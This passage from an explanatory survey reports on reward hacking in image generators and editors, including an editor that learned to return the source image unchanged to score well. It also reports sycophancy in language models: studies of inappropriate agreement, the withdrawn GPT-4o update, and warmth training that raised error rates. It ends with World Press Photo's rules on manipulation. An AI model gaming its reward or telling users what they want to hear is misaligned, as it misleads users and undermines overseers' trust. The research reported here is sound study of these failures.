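The larger model started from a higher level, and HPS training lowered both its consistency and its realism. This resembles image restoration, where accuracy and realism can improve together until a system gets close to the limit, though two model sizes are weak evidence for a general rule. Faithfulness scores on a separate benchmark, EvalAlign, fell slightly after HPS training at both sizes, from 0.764 to 0.757 for the small model and from 0.869 to 0.854 for the large one.

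Adding ArtifactReward to HPS greatly raised realism, barely changed consistency and lowered the aesthetic score. Hong and colleagues attribute the aesthetic loss to less exaggerated colour, which suggests that part of the appeal gained from HPS training was just saturation. HPS combined with the detector did better than HPS alone on consistency and realism at both sizes. Appeal and faithfulness therefore don't always conflict in training, at least for generators at this level.

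### When a higher score stops meaning a better picture

Liu and colleagues saw similar problems with a different kind of reward model, which scores the generator's compressed internal version of an image without converting it to pixels. They checked progress with PickScore, another preference model, not used in that training. Both scores rose at first, but in longer runs PickScore levelled off or fell, while the training reward fluctuated or reached a plateau. By training step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts hadn't mentioned any, and drifting towards an anime style when the prompt didn't ask for a photograph. The penalty for departing from the starting model delayed these problems.

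They also noticed that their reward model tended to score an attractive image that differed slightly from the prompt above a plainer one that followed it strictly. They suspect that most reward models built on vision networks share this bias, but give no figures for it.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a related effect in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on HPS alone and compared its images with the starting model's, prompt by prompt. The trained model scored higher on HPS for 88 percent of prompts, but matched the prompt better, as measured by CLIP, for only 37 percent. This is partly because CLIP is hard to improve. Even training on CLIP itself reached only 53 percent, though that is still far above 37 percent.

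Meanwhile, the average CLIP score rose from 0.337 to 0.350, so large gains on a minority of prompts must have outweighed smaller losses elsewhere. A developer who looked only at the average would have concluded that HPS training improved prompt matching. The trained model beat the starting model on all four reward models that Ba and colleagues used for only 8 percent of prompts.

Their explanation is that prompts differ in how high a good image can score. They generated 50 images for each of 20 prompts, and found that the range of scores varied considerably from prompt to prompt. Standard training ignores this and minimizes a loss of the form

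$$L(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R_k(x)$$

where $R_k$ are the rewards, $w_k$ their weights, and $C$ a single target for every prompt. A foggy car park at dawn may never score as high as a peacock in sunlight, however well the generator draws it. Once the car park is as good as it can be, the loss still calls for a higher score, and the only ways left to get one are to add things that the reward model favours, such as colour, light or a human figure.

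The value of $C$ can't be the cause, because subtracting the reward from a different constant wouldn't change the direction of any update. The loss has no point at which an image counts as good enough for its prompt. Ba and colleagues add one by setting each prompt's target from the best of 50 images generated in advance. Human judges preferred the resulting generator to the starting model in 76 percent of comparisons.

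They also blame weak reward models, and expect models that predict people's choices more accurately to be harder to exploit. On two sets of human choices, CLIP predicted the preferred image 60 percent of the time and HPS 73 percent, while two newer models reached about 88 percent. Greater accuracy may help with artifacts and garish colours, which people dislike when they notice them, but it doesn't help when the raters' own taste conflicts with the prompt.

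### Prompts that ask for something unattractive

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested that conflict directly. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to ask for qualities that rating guides treat as faults, such as murky light, clashing colours or a bleak mood. Generators made one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten version. The reward models then scored both images against the rewritten caption, so the deliberately unattractive image should usually have scored higher. The same language model also judged which image fitted the rewritten caption better, and its judgments agreed strongly with human ratings.

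HPSv3, a recent version of HPS, gave the better-fitting image the higher score in only 38 percent of pairs, although it was the most accurate model in Liu and colleagues' comparison at predicting people's choices on standard test sets. An older version, HPSv2.1, scored the better-fitting image higher in 57 percent of pairs. CLIP, the network from which HPSv2.1 was developed, did so in 91 percent, without any training on preferences. CLIP could evidently recognize what the prompts asked for, and further training on human choices had largely overridden this.

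How developers choose training data can make the problem worse. According to Guo and colleagues, HPSv3's developers accepted only annotators who agreed with professional artists at least 80 percent of the time, and kept only image pairs for which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95 percent. This gives clean data but discards most of the cases in which people's tastes differ.

The bias extends to real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 pictures that photographers had deliberately made blurred, grainy, badly exposed or otherwise unpolished, and generated a clean picture of the same subject for each. Even when the prompt asked for the unpolished style, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

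Preference training also affects how image models handle emotions. Guo and colleagues edited pictures of happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, then tested whether scoring models rated the edited version higher for a prompt requesting the negative emotion. HPSv3, which was trained on human preferences, scored the angry face higher in 19 percent of cases and the sad one in 44 percent. BLIP, an image-text model without preference training, did so about 95 percent of the time for both. DanceFlux, a generator that developers had trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, produced happy faces on request but usually failed with the negative emotions. The generator it was based on produced all four emotions about equally well.

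Guo and colleagues accept that the models work as their makers intended, by finding images that most people like. They object to applying that standard when a user has asked for something else. A default only matters when the prompt leaves a choice open, even if most users want attractive pictures, and these prompts were explicit. The bias also appears to be avoidable. In the same tests, Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to one team's particular taste, followed the prompts for unattractive images better than related models did, and Google's Nano Banana did better still.

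### Attractive faces

Raters' preference for attractive faces can pass into an image generator. For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. All were presented as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. The researchers compared only the two real faces to rule out differences in how well a generator had drawn them. Participants still tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher. The effect was weaker, but still present, when they were asked to judge image fidelity or quality rather than aesthetic preference.

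Mannering and colleagues then used software to vary 40 facial attributes one at a time and recorded how the scores of five preference models changed. For four models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, from 0.49 to 0.68. The exception was ImageReward, at 0.30. Its raters' instructions stressed fidelity and matching the prompt, which fits the result of the ranking study. CLIP showed no such pattern.

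To test whether the reward itself causes the change, researchers left the generator's weights alone and searched for a starting noise pattern that produced a higher-scoring image. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face" and the reward was HPSv2.1. Before the search, the generator PixArt-α followed the prompt well, with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After twenty steps, the average was 0.87. The reward rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though the images now showed the opposite of what the prompt asked for.

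Only the noise changed, so the reward must have caused the shift. The measurement of that shift depends on another network's estimate of attractiveness, but the published examples show the change clearly enough. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) applied the same method with HPS and ImageReward. It reports that varied subjects converged on White ones and that optimizing for reward models increased sexualized depiction.

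### Unrequested changes in edited photographs

Editing software starts from a source image, so anyone can compare it with the result and check for changes that nobody requested. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (Ilyosbekov, 2026) tested how five current commercial configurations, including GPT Image 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1, previewed cosmetic surgery on synthetic faces. Each prompt requested a change to either the nose or the jaw and neck, and ruled out skin smoothing, wrinkle removal and beauty filters. The most common failure was still general beautification, with smoother skin, whiter teeth and slightly larger eyes.

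Ilyosbekov measured the average colour change in a part of the face that should have stayed the same. The median was 3.14, nearly half the 6.6 measured in the region the editor was supposed to change. Pasting only that region of the edited image onto the original photograph cut the unwanted change to 0.04. The study was small, with 151 usable edits and one attempt per condition, but it tested recent products with very explicit instructions.

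A much larger study found similar losses in older editors. Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, gave six editors sequences of four instructions about hair, accessories or pose, and evaluated about a million images. They used face-recognition software to measure similarity to the original person, which for most editors was 22 to 32 percent lower on average over the four edits. The editors made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions, such as changing the hair colour when the instruction mentioned only the style. Such changes were more common on older faces and, in one of the two photograph collections, on the faces of dark-skinned men.

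*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined skin tone in 5,040 edits of 84 portraits. None of the instructions asked to change skin tone, but 62 to 71 percent of the results had lighter skin, depending on the editor. The figure was 72 to 75 percent for Black and Indian sitters and 44 percent for White sitters. These percentages come from AI judges, and human raters saw a weaker effect. On a scale where 3 means no change and 5 is the lightest, the three editors' average scores ranged from 3.46 to 3.64 with AI judges and from 3.18 to 3.22 with human raters. The human raters also found that the effect differed by race.

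Training with the reward models described above would be expected to produce beautified and lightened faces, but these studies tested fully trained editing models, so they can't show that reward training was responsible. The photographs used in earlier training may include many retouched or light-skinned faces, which could have the same effect.

Choosing image-editing software by the wrong scores can cause a similar loss, even without reward training. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026) compared settings for software that edits images of the retina. For two of the three methods, the settings chosen to keep the image recognizable as the same eye made weaker edits, but these were only slightly less realistic and successful. When the choice ignored identity, readers took the worst-affected method's edited images for a different eye more often than for the same eye.

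Rewards designed for editing can also miss these changes. *CoCoEdit* (2026) notes that the usual reward models score the whole edited image against the instruction and often can't detect small differences from the source. *PreserveReward* therefore trains its scoring model with a teacher model that also receives the complete source and edited images and checks object counts, positions and layout.

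Rewarding an editor for staying close to the source can also lead to reward hacking. In *Trust Your Critic* (2026), an editor trained on a weighted sum of two scores, one for following the instruction and one for consistency with the source, learned to return the source image unchanged. With equal weights, doing nothing scores 0 for the instruction and 1 for consistency, an average of 0.5, while a clumsy attempt at the edit that scores 0.5 and 0.4 averages only 0.45. Near-copies can also score well in evaluations. When asked for a facelift, FLUX 3, one of Ilyosbekov's commercial editors, returned near-copies of the original, and its median score for keeping changes in the right place was a perfect 1.000.

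Rewarding consistency can make edited images worse even when the score covers only the object that matters. *ProductConsistency* (2026) tested a reward for edited product photographs that compared only the product before and after the edit. It produced the highest automated similarity scores of the rewards tested, but the pictures looked worse and didn't follow the instructions.

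## How rewards for approval change language models

Chatbot developers train their models in much the same way as the makers of image generators, except that people compare written answers instead of pictures. A well-documented fault of the resulting models is *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. Agreeing with a correct claim is not sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measure only inappropriate agreement, where the situation called for correction, qualification or resistance.

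### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 percent.

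To see whether human feedback encouraged this, they analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons published by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well they matched the user's beliefs, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs had one of the strongest effects, but raters also favored truthful answers.

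A difference of six points can still matter a great deal after training. As with the two sunsets, training with a weak drift penalty turns a mild preference into a strong tendency. Suppose a model initially gives an agreeable answer and a candid one equally often, and raters choose the agreeable one 56 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model gives the agreeable answer about 11 times as often as the candid one. Training amplifies a preference for truthfulness in the same way, so the result depends on how often agreeableness and truthfulness conflict and which earns the higher score when they do.

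Sharma and colleagues tested such conflicts with 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 percent of the time. Human raters, who weren't allowed to look anything up, also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

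The researchers then had a model write 4,096 answers to each misconception, with instructions to be sycophantic, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the selected answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth. In roughly half of these cases, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher. Optimizing for approval doesn't always make a model more sycophantic, though. In a different test, using the same reward model to choose among up to 32 ordinary answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy the researchers measured.

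Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, looked at HH-RLHF again along with two other datasets. They calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Correct factual claims | Wrong moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
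| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public voting site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even this preference could teach a model a general link between agreement and reward. The figure for Chatbot Arena may be large because its users judge answers to their own messages, so someone who is wrong about a quarrel may be voting on whether to be told so.

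The problem persists when an AI judge replaces human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using a judge whose scoring instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than with instructions that played down the same values. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Values chosen at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

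### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open model families whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and then train it on preferences. Across three tests of each family, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered sycophancy in four and left it unchanged in one.

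The example answers had a much larger effect on social sycophancy, which includes validating users and accepting their framing. In SmolLM3, one of the three model families, the score rose from 41 to 77 percent at that stage, then fell to 74 percent after preference training.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models rarely drop a stated answer when a user objects, while every later version tested does so. Yang and colleagues found that base models also drop their answers at high rates. Base models are awkward to test because they often continue the text with questions of their own, which may explain some of the disagreement.

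These results rule out the explanation that a neutral model learns flattery only from votes. Human approval could still be part of the cause, because it may have shaped the example answers. OpenAI describes its example answers as "written by humans or existing models", and an existing model may already have learned to please raters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training.

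OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company didn't publish the weights, but as with mixed rewards for images, giving one signal more weight can change which answer gets the highest total reward, even if the scores from each signal stay the same.

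OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users and compared their button clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users. These all measure approval or engagement, so a model that had become better at winning approval was likely to pass. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it.

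OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good. It also planned to add an opt-in trial phase and to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction. It did not promise in either account to stop using the buttons as a reward.

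OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is uncertain how much the buttons contributed. The company also suspected that memory had made the problem worse in some cases, and later evidence makes this plausible. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points.

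### Training models to sound warmer

A friendly manner might cause errors even without a reward for approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on GPT-4o and four open models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations with people, making them sound warmer while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten replies.

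The researchers compared the original and warm models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, depending on the task. The warm models made more errors on all four:

| Test | Subject | Increase in errors, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | Medicine | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
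| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

After adjustment for model and task, the average increase was 7.43 points. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In an example on the Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study, most models confirm that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warm model begins its reply by calling coughing "an interesting response".

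Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the increase in errors. The warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that did worse on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. Simply instructing three of the models to be warm also tended to increase errors, though less consistently.

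The most informative check used the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Three models trained on these replies did about as well as the original models or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report in their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), that they made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any fact lost when the replies were made warm would probably be missing from the cold replies too, so it couldn't easily explain the difference between the warm and cold models.

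The experiment gives good evidence that training a model on warm replies makes it less accurate, but it doesn't separate the effect of a kind voice from that of affirming people. The rewriting instructions called for friendly wording, reassurance and "acknowledging and validating their feelings". A model trained on thousands of validating replies may learn to validate users' beliefs as well.

### Warm and accurate at once

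Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training data caused much of the loss in accuracy. They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, some with warm replies and some with the original ones. Models trained on the original replies often lost as much accuracy as those trained on warm replies. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 74 to 65 percent with either set of replies.

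This conflicts with the cold-training result. The two teams used different amounts of data and mostly different models. Shi and colleagues also kept the original tone, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues removed the warmth. Old ChatGPT conversations may also be poor training material for models that can already answer better than ChatGPT did then.

Shi and colleagues next built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tasks in their tests. One version used warm replies throughout. In the other, replies were direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when users sought agreement and warm for emotional support.

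With warm replies throughout, Llama's counselling score rose by 0.14 on a scale of about 5, while its accuracy on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA didn't change. This is direct evidence that a model can become somewhat warmer without losing factual accuracy. However, Llama's score on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure fell from 0.50 to 0.27. With varied tone, that score fell only to 0.42, and it rose for one of the other two models.

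Varying the tone also made Llama less sycophantic. The share of opinion questions on which it didn't simply side with the user rose from only 3.7 percent to 9.6 percent. But even this better training method lowered its score for writing code from 0.43 to 0.32. The training examples came from the same kinds of sources as the tests, which probably made accuracy easier to preserve than it would be in a general-purpose chatbot.

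### What users prefer

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on 2,000 Reddit forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong.

The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Those whose behaviour was endorsed felt 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to score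 endorsement higher.

The comparison was between approval and disapproval, with no neutral chatbot in between. A gentler form of candour might have cost less.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, come closer to testing that. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, different standing instructions and compared the resulting versions with the uninstructed model. They told the objective version to put accuracy first but remain respectful. On questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, it was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the uninstructed model and 8.7 percent for a strongly sycophantic version.

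About 400 people then used these versions, half to discuss policy and half to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But the sycophantic versions didn't score significantly higher than the uninstructed model, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time on one set of opinion questions. Each study had around 50 people per version, so it could have missed small differences. The results still suggest that this model was already agreeable enough to get most of the approval available, and that making it more accurate would reduce that approval.

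*SWAY* (2026) compared how models respond to different phrasings of a user's view. Three Claude models had much lower sycophancy scores than Llama and Mistral models in most conditions. When users stated their view of a personal dilemma plainly and with moderate confidence, the Claude models scored about 0.2 and the other two scored above 0.6.

People may also like candour more when they are trying to get something done. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of 24 novices working on machine-learning problems, participants rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for alternative ideas, engagement and how much they felt they had improved. But one participant rejected its correct advice and then rated the chatbot unreliable for giving it.

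### Flattery without a false statement

Brightening a photograph can make dusk look like afternoon while leaving every object in place. A chatbot's reply can likewise mislead without containing anything false. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you", which can't be confirmed or refuted by checking a reference source.

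Chatbots sometimes flatter users with predictions that nobody can check yet. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which users had developed delusions and found that 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages attributed grand significance to the user. One chatbot told a user that their idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". These conversations were selected because they had gone badly, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use.

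The comparison with toning is only partly right, because a warm tone did little of the harm in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A friendly, human-like reply affected people's judgment of the conflict no more than a neutral, machine-like one. The effect depended on whether the reply endorsed the user. Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so they are more like a photograph cropped to leave someone out.

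A photograph can be checked against the camera file, but a chatbot asked about a quarrel has only one side's account. Researchers can get around this by changing only what the user seems to want. Sharma and colleagues asked models for comments on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, then asked again with a line such as "I wrote this" or "I really dislike this" added. Compared with the first comments, which served as the reference original, the new ones were more positive or more negative to suit the user, although the work was the same. Naveed and Fain used a similar test, presenting the same dispute once from each side to see whether the model clears whoever is asking of blame.

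These tests detect a model that changes its verdict to suit the user, but they would miss one that praised every poem equally. Detecting uniform flattery requires an outside standard. Cheng and colleagues used one such standard, verdicts from Reddit, but they acknowledge that those verdicts may reflect the norms of one community.

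## News photography: forbidden changes and the record of enforcement

News organisations can check a photograph against the camera file, and they base a fairly simple rule on this comparison. A photographer may not add, remove or move anything in the picture, but may adjust brightness, contrast and colour within limits. Editors and contest organisers have found the ban on content changes much easier to apply than the limits on tone. Neither restriction stops a photographer from staging a scene or writing a false caption.

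### A rule that newsrooms share

World Press Photo, the Amsterdam foundation that runs a leading photojournalism contest, had a practical reason to find out how widely the profession accepts this rule. From 2009 it allowed only retouching that met "currently accepted standards in the industry", but nobody had checked whether such standards existed. In June 2014 it commissioned David Campbell to investigate. For *The Integrity of the Image* (Campbell, 2014), he approached 95 people in 19 countries, including picture editors, agency directors and experts in digital forensics. Forty-five in 15 countries answered, and he also collected written codes of ethics.

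All the organisations in Campbell's study rejected adding or removing content in news and documentary pictures, but accepted minor adjustments such as limited cropping, toning and conversion to black and white. The only retouching they generally allowed was removing dust marks or scratches, though some also blurred faces or number plates where the law or their own judgment required it. These limits did not apply to fashion pictures. Most organisations relied on habit and the convictions of their picture editors, and Campbell received only two written policies from outside North America, but the unwritten habits matched the written codes.

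Campbell concentrated on well-regarded organisations, and fewer than half of the people he approached replied. Those who did were also describing their own standards to a researcher working for a contest. The study is good evidence of what senior editors think photographers should do, but weak evidence of how photographers behave.

The code of the National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), an American professional body, forbids members to manipulate images in any way that can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, forbids its photographers in its own code to add or remove any element digitally, or to correct red eyes caused by a flash. An editor can apply the AP rule knowing only what the photographer did to the file, without having to judge the effect on a viewer as the NPPA rule requires.

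Employers have often enforced the stricter version. In January 2014 the Associated Press cut ties with Narciso Contreras, a freelance photographer who had removed a colleague's video camera from the corner of a picture of a Syrian fighter. The camera's absence would hardly have changed what a reader believed about the war. Campbell lists Contreras with Brian Walski and Adnan Hajj among photographers who lost their jobs for adding or removing content, in some cases with minimal effect on a picture's meaning. Walski made a larger change while covering Iraq for the *Los Angeles Times* in 2003, when he combined two frames into one with a stronger composition.

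World Press Photo made the same distinction in 2010, when it disqualified Stepan Rudik for removing a detail from a photograph. Rudik had also corrected the colour, straightened the frame and darkened its edges. Those changes probably altered the look of the picture far more than removing the detail did, but the contest didn't count them against him.

Under a ban this strict, editors don't have to argue about meaning. Two people who compare a picture with the camera file will nearly always agree on whether a video camera is missing, even if they disagree about whether it matters. Campbell adds that a few doctored pictures can damage trust in news photographs generally, so the harm from manipulation doesn't depend mainly on how common it is.

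### How much toning is too much

None of Campbell's respondents could say where a minor adjustment becomes an excessive one. They judged each picture separately, gave a lot of weight to how the photographer had seen the scene, and suggested there would never be a clear line. Written policies used words such as "normal", "subtle" and "moderate", and often referred to traditional darkroom practice. Campbell considers darkroom practice a poor guide, because a skilled printer could fake almost anything that way. Reuters was one of the few organisations to list the Photoshop tools its photographers could use.

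The vagueness matters because a change of tone can mislead as badly as a change of content. In 1994 *Time* magazine darkened O. J. Simpson's police photograph for its cover. In 1997 a Swiss tabloid recoloured a pool of water at the site of the Luxor massacre to look like a stream of blood. Photographers have also lost jobs for altering colour, as Patrick Schneider did in 2006 when *The Charlotte Observer* dismissed him for turning a brownish sky behind a firefighter bright orange.

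Forensic experts found no manipulation in Paul Hansen's World Press Photo of the Year for 2012, but critics still complained that it looked "overcooked". Campbell rejects that objection because, in his view, a digital photograph has no original version for the processed one to depart from. Each point on a camera's sensor records only one of three colours, so software calculates the other two thirds of the colour values from neighbouring points. It then sets the white balance and contrast. Photographers who shoot JPEGs accept the manufacturer's choices, while those who keep the raw sensor data make those choices later.

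The argument works better for tone than for content. Calculating a pixel's colour from its neighbours doesn't normally add a person to the street or remove one, so the camera file can show whether a bystander was in the frame, but not how dark the street should look. This probably explains much of why the part of the rule on content works better than the part on tone, although cameras that generate their own detail make even the content part less secure.

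Campbell proposed asking photographers for the unmodified file and a record of everything they had done to the picture. Editors could then check the work before publication instead of looking for signs of forgery afterwards. The record would show exactly how much a photographer had darkened a sky, but someone would still have to decide whether it was too much.

### What the 2026 contest allows

World Press Photo's current rules turn the newsroom consensus into something closer to a specification:

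| Change to the photograph | Status | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cropping out extraneous details; removing sensor dust or scratches on scanned film | Allowed | – |
| Adding, rearranging, reversing, distorting or removing people or objects | Banned | Organisers |
| Generative fill | Banned | Automatic disqualification |
| Enlargement with AI tools | Banned | Immediate breach of the rules |
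| AI denoising and automatic adjustments of levels, colour or contrast | Allowed to a limited extent | Organisers and jury |
| Colours that diverge significantly from the original | Banned | Jury |
| Toning that significantly obscures or eliminates information | Banned | Jury |

The exception for cropping lets a photographer crop out a trash can at the edge of the frame, but not cover it with copied grass. Either way the viewer never learns about the can, but the copied grass shows something false, while a crop leaves everything still in the picture where it really was. World Press Photo even bans copying material along a border to make a neat crop possible. Its other examples of banned changes include removing shadows, reflected spots of light and marks on a person's body.

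Under the limit on lost information, extreme toning counts as a content change. Darkening a background until a bystander disappears removes the bystander just as painting over them would. Many changes fall between this and an ordinary adjustment, and the jury decides which are significant.

AI tools are harder to place in either category. World Press Photo permits them if they don't significantly change the image as a whole, introduce new information or remove information that the camera captured. It says enlargement tools such as Adobe Super Resolution always fail this test because they introduce new information. It permits denoising software up to a point. According to World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2024 Contest* (2024), the jury excluded two entries that year for heavy use of an AI denoising tool, because at full strength the tool adds information.

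A limit on strength makes sense, but the slider setting is only a rough guide to how much detail the software invented, because a noisy night picture is missing far more detail than a sharp daylight one.

World Press Photo's *Judging Procedures 2026 Contest* also limits phone photographs to the phone's standard shooting mode, which rules out portrait mode, panoramas, creative lighting effects and high dynamic range (HDR) mode.

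### Comparing an entry with the camera file

Since 2014, World Press Photo has required camera files from photographers who reach the later rounds of its contest. According to its *Verification process*, a raw file is enough by itself. A photographer who shot in JPEG must send at least seven consecutive frames, with the entry in the middle, and phone users must email the same number of frames directly from the phone. Photographers who used film send an unedited scan and a contact sheet.

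The extra frames presumably guard against a forged original. Someone could remove a lamp post from one JPEG and present the result as the camera's own file, but removing it consistently from seven frames would be much harder. The extra frames should also help against a trick Campbell describes, in which a forger displays an altered picture on a high-resolution monitor and photographs the screen.

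Two independent analysts then compare each entry with its original. They load both into Photoshop as layers, resize and align them, and switch back and forth to see what changes. They also combine the layers using blending modes. A common one subtracts one layer from the other, so identical areas turn black and a missing object shows up as a bright patch. According to World Press Photo's *How is manipulation detected?*, the analysts also compare histograms, which count the pixels at each brightness level, to see whether darkening or lightening has destroyed information. Sometimes they brighten or darken the original to see what it contained. They view everything at full size, since small alterations disappear when a picture is shrunk to fit the screen.

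The analysts report what has changed. If someone has altered the content, the organisers exclude the entry and may also exclude the photographer's other entries. If the problem is tone, the seven-member global jury debates it and decides. When the jury excludes one overworked photograph from a story, the story's other photographs can still compete as single pictures.

This division of labour developed from experience. In 2016 the jury compared each entry with its original and ruled on both cloning, which means copying one part of a picture over another, and changes to tone. It spent little time on cloning but debated tone at length, and it needed five votes out of seven to exclude an entry. In 2018 the foundation began excluding clear cases of cloning automatically. World Press Photo's *Technical Report 2018 Photo Contest* (2018) also describes a five-year ban for photographers excluded twice,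 which by then applied to four people.

### How many finalists failed

In 2015 the World Press Photo contest disqualified so many late-round entries that it awarded only two of the three prizes for sports stories. TIME reported that the jury had rejected 20 percent of the entries in the penultimate round. Lars Boering, the foundation's managing director, didn't think anyone had meant to deceive. He said some photographers "can't resist the temptation to aesthetically enhance their images" by removing small details or toning excessively. Patrick Baz, a member of the awards committee, said the disqualified photographers included "some of the biggest names in photography", according to iMediaEthics' *World Press Photo Entries*.

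The foundation also gave a figure of 22 percent for 2015, compared with 8 percent for 2014. World Press Photo's *The 2016 Photo Contest* (2016), its first public technical report, suggests why the 2015 figures differ. Of the 100 entries analysed, the jury excluded 12 for cloning and 8 for toning. Two more were eliminated because the photographers hadn't supplied their files, which would bring the total to 22.

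These are the contests for which the foundation published comparable counts:

| Contest | Entries checked | Excluded for content | Excluded for tone | Share excluded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 100 | 12 | 8 | 20% |
| 2016 | 174 | 7 | 22 | 17% |
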